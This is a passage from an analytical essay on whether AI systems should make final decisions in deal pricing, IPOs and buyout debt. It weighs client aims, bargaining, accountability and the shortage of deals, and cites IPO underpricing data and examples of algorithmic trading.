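### The argument against AI as the final decision-maker

The case for leaving these decisions to people rests on four premises.

1. The right choice depends on the client's aims.
2. The other parties bargain, and they hold private information.
3. Someone must be answerable for the choice.
4. Deals are too few and too different for an AI system to establish a reliable record.

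If all four premises are true, a bank or a client should use AI to calculate and perhaps to recommend, but leave the decision to a person. However, each premise faces a serious objection, and some are easier to defend than others.

### The client's aims

Suppose the invented company has two bids. One is $25 a share in cash, with no obstacles to closing. The other is $27, but there is a 15% chance that a competition regulator blocks it and the shares drop to $20. The second bid is worth $25.95 on average (85% of $27 plus 15% of $20), 95 cents more than the first. A board that expects to lose its best engineers during a year of regulatory review might still take the $25.

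Many financing choices can't be settled from a company's accounts. Gibson Dunn, for example, asks companies planning an IPO whether they want several classes of shares so that the main owner keeps control, and how much of the money raised should go to the company rather than to existing shareholders who are selling.

The board can state its aims to the AI system, which may then apply them more consistently than eight tired directors would. But for the system to choose between the two bids, the board has to say how much it values certainty. If the figure is above 95 cents a share, the system will pick the $25 bid, and if it is below, the $27 bid. The directors therefore choose the bid when they set that figure.

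Directors may also disagree about the figure, or not know what they want until they see what they would have to give up for it. So the objection shows that people can decide earlier, by setting a rule such as "accept nothing below $26" and letting a system act within it, but someone with authority over the company still has to choose the rule.

### Bargaining and private information

Prices in a deal depend on what each side knows and is willing to reveal. In early October 2026, prospective investors put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month. A sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November lowered the range under discussion to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Any model built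 from public documents in early October would have lacked the information that led investors to make the first cut.

Human bankers would have lacked this information too. Khaleej Times reports that bankers on the same IPO complained of delays in getting the company's financial projections. But people can get information by asking. A fund manager whose written order says $76 may tell a banker she has known for ten years that she would go to $80. The banker can then type that into the AI system, so this is a reason to have people talk to investors, but not a reason to have them make the final choice.

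A better argument is that an opponent could study an AI system. If a seller's system accepts any bid above $24, a buyer who works this out will offer $24.01, even if it would have paid $27. That would cost the invented company's shareholders about $150 million. The buyer might work it out by running the same commercial AI model on the same public filings many times, which nobody can do with a board of directors. But confidential instructions would make the system harder to predict, and some boards are predictable too. Of the four premises, this one supports the conclusion least.

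### Someone to answer for the choice

If a sale price turns out to be too low, shareholders will want to know who accepted it and why, which is a reason to have a person decide. An objection is that a firm stays liable even when it delegates the decision. For example, a bank that let an AI agent set an offer price would still be responsible under FINRA's rules.

This is right about the law, but liability may not be worth much to the client. Engagement letters commonly limit what a client can recover from its bank, and the bank's fee is small compared with a pricing error of $100 million or more. Compensation also comes late, as it did for Rural/Metro's shareholders. Keeping their protection under section 141(e) is therefore not the only reason directors need someone who can explain the advice before the deal.

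Banks face a similar problem when they estimate losses on their own loans. Accounting advisers interviewed in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) said that banks use AI to refresh credit scores and property values, but generally not to set the amount they hold against bad loans. One of them, Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly, said that banks must be able to show regulators and auditors which factors the AI used and how it turned them into the estimate. Loan losses should be easier to delegate to AI than merger prices, because a bank has thousands of loans and eventually learns which ones went unpaid. Nachand had not seen any bank correct its accounts because of bad data from an AI loan-loss model, so the caution isn't a response to known failures.

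GlobalCapital's *AI has limited role to play in a business based on trust* goes further and argues that what clients really buy from a bank is trust. That may be true of many clients, though a trade publication read by bankers is likely to take that view. A client could also come to trust an AI system with a long public record of good prices.

### Too few deals, and a weak human record

Such a record would take a long time to build. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) counts only 90 IPOs in the United States in 2025 and 21 in 2008, excluding very low-priced shares and several special kinds of listing. The deals also differ so much that the price of a biotech company with no sales is a poor guide to the price of a software company.

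But people haven't priced IPOs well either. In 2025, shares in US IPOs closed their first day of trading an average of 29.3% above the offer price, and the median rise was 13.7%. If the companies had sold at the closing price, they would have raised $13.1 billion more, which Ritter calls money left on the table. From 1980 to 2025, the average first-day rise across 9,343 IPOs was 19.0%, and companies left a total of $250 billion on the table. IPOs are also underpriced on average in every country covered in *IPOs are, on average, underpriced everywhere* (Ritter, 2026).

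The figures vary with the sample. WilmerHale's *2026 IPO Report* (2026) gives a median rise of 5% for 2025, while Reuters' *Strong market debuts raise questions over cautious IPO pricing* gives an average rise of 36% for the 20 biggest American IPOs in the earlier part of that year. Of the 2025 IPOs in Ritter's data, 24.4% closed below the offer price.

The first day's close is not a company's true value, so not all of a first-day rise should be treated as a pricing error. Axios (2025) reported that by mid-December, none of the ten IPOs with the largest first-day rises of 2025 was still above its first-day close. PYMNTS's *AI Unease Derails Big Year for Tech IPOs* (2026) reported that by the following February, 75% of the technology companies that listed in 2025 were trading below their offer price. In hindsight, one could say that the bankers had priced most of these companies' shares too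 high. Circle was an exception, trading at nearly double its offer price.

Companies may also want their shares to rise on the first day. Mint's *The great, big, boring SpaceX IPO* calls an increase of 10% to 30% normal for a large technology company and a sign of good pricing. SpaceX sold shares at $135 and they closed at $160.95, although by mid-July they had fallen below $135. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. The 980 million shares therefore sold for about $13.9 billion less than their closing value, a larger gap than for all 90 of the 2025 IPOs combined. But the gap was under 1% of Anthropic's value at the close, counting staff options and similar rights, and the owners might reasonably have accepted it to avoid a first-day fall. The next day the shares dropped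 8.5%.

Since 1980, IPO shares priced above their published range have risen 50% on average on the first day of trading, compared with 12% for those priced within the range and 3% for those priced below it. Everyone involved knows before trading starts whether the price is above the range, so a company that wanted to raise as much as possible could have used that fact to charge more. A common explanation for why companies don't is that investors reveal strong demand only if the bank leaves them some of the profit.

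The bank's own interests may also play a part. Banks earned about $550 million from Anthropic's IPO, or roughly 0.7% of the money raised. At that rate, an offer price $10 higher would have brought the sellers $9.8 billion more but the banks only about $66 million more. The investors who would have paid the extra $9.8 billion are also the banks' clients. Rule 5131 forbids banks to give investors IPO shares in return for excessive fees, or to give shares to executives to win their companies' business, but it doesn't forbid setting a low price.

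An AI system without these interests might set better prices, but showing this would take many years. Suppose first-day price rises have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and AI pricing would reduce the average rise by 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 1,000 IPOs priced by AI and 1,000 priced by people. At 90 IPOs a year, split evenly between the two, that would take about 22 years.

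Banks could learn faster if they had an AI system record a price for every IPO just before the committee met, then compared its price and the committee's with later trading. Nachand suggests a similar side-by-side test for loan losses. The comparison would have to use new deals, because a model's training data may include the outcomes of old ones. It also couldn't show how investors would have reacted to the AI's price, and for a takeover bid that a board refused, there may be no later price to compare. The shortage of deals is a good reason not to let AI decide today, but for IPOs that reason could weaken within a few years.

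### Algorithms that already quote prices

Trading firms' algorithms quote share prices all day, and dealers use similar systems to answer price requests on many bonds. Nobody approves each quote. If the four premises implied that a machine should never set a price, they would rule out a practice that works well most of the time.

The main difference is that a trading algorithm sets prices repeatedly. If it makes 10,000 trades in a morning, its owner can soon see whether its prices are too high or too low and adjust it. The errors are also small. If it misprices 1,000 shares by 1% at $24, the firm loses $240. The invented company's shareholders would lose about $12.7 million if its board sold the whole company for 1% too little, and they couldn't reverse the sale afterward.

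A trading firm also risks mostly its own money and has the simple aim of making a profit within set risk limits. People choose those limits and can switch the system off. When the controls fail, losses can be severe even in ordinary shares. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Dealers still tend to pass very large or unusual bond trades, which have fewer precedents to learn from, to a human trader.

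The comparison suggests that how often a decision recurs and how easily someone can undo it matter more than whether it involves a price. A company that borrows every week for a few weeks at a time could let an algorithm accept the rate within a limit set by its treasurer. Allocating IPO stock is closer to trading than setting the offer price is, because a bank may handle hundreds of orders in one deal. FinanceAsia's *Why it may not be long before AI is applied* argued some years ago that AI could do this, although bankers like to call it more art than science. The $900 million of buyout debt is at the other extreme, since the owner will choose it once and live with it for years.

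### Approving a single recommendation

A person can formally have the final say without making the decision. For example, an AI agent might send the owner one page that recommends debt of six times EBITDA, shows the 83% gain and ends with a box to tick. An owner who ticks it has authorised $900 million of borrowing without comparing it with any alternative. Automation bias and deadlines make this more likely.

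Bankers can have too little time to question a number even when no AI is involved. The night before Anthropic was due to file its price range, a law firm sent the banks a document with the wrong range and share numbers, then asked them to disregard it. The correct filing arrived at around 2 a.m. New York time, and the banks had several hours to sign off, according to Khaleej Times. That was enough time to catch a typing error but hardly enough to reconsider whether the range was right.

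The owner can't make a real choice without at least one serious alternative. One could be debt of 5.5 times EBITDA, which leaves the company only $1.75 million short after a 25% fall and gives a 74% gain if the value rises to $2,000 million. Another is not buying the company. Whoever writes the request should also ask which options the system rejected, because listing debt of three, six and nine times EBITDA makes six look moderate.

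The page should state the downside of each option and who would bear the loss. For example, it could say that the extra $150 million of debt raises the gain in the good case by 16 percentage points, but that a 19% fall in EBITDA, rather than a 28% fall, would then leave the company short of cash. This is more useful than "Six times EBITDA offers higher returns with manageable risk", which leaves out the size of the trade-off. Krumdick and colleagues note that the final decision on a deal also depends on matters outside the financial model, such as legal checks and market conditions, so the page should have room for those too.

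The decision-maker must also be free to refuse. A board that has announced a sale, lost two other bidders and promised staff an answer by Friday can't easily say no, however many options it is given. Preparing for an IPO and a sale at the same time, as Gibson Dunn suggests, costs more but gives the board an alternative if the price is too low. Before it sees any recommendation, the board can also write down the lowest price or the most debt it would accept, so that it has to justify to itself any later change.

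All this takes time, and people who can overrule an AI system will sometimes do so when it is right. That is a real problem when the question has a correct answer, such as how much interest the company will owe, and a board should not overrule a correct calculation. It is different when the family picks five times EBITDA because it couldn't bear to lose the company. If the next five years go well, the family will have earned less than it would have by following the system's recommendation, but that won't show that it chose wrongly.
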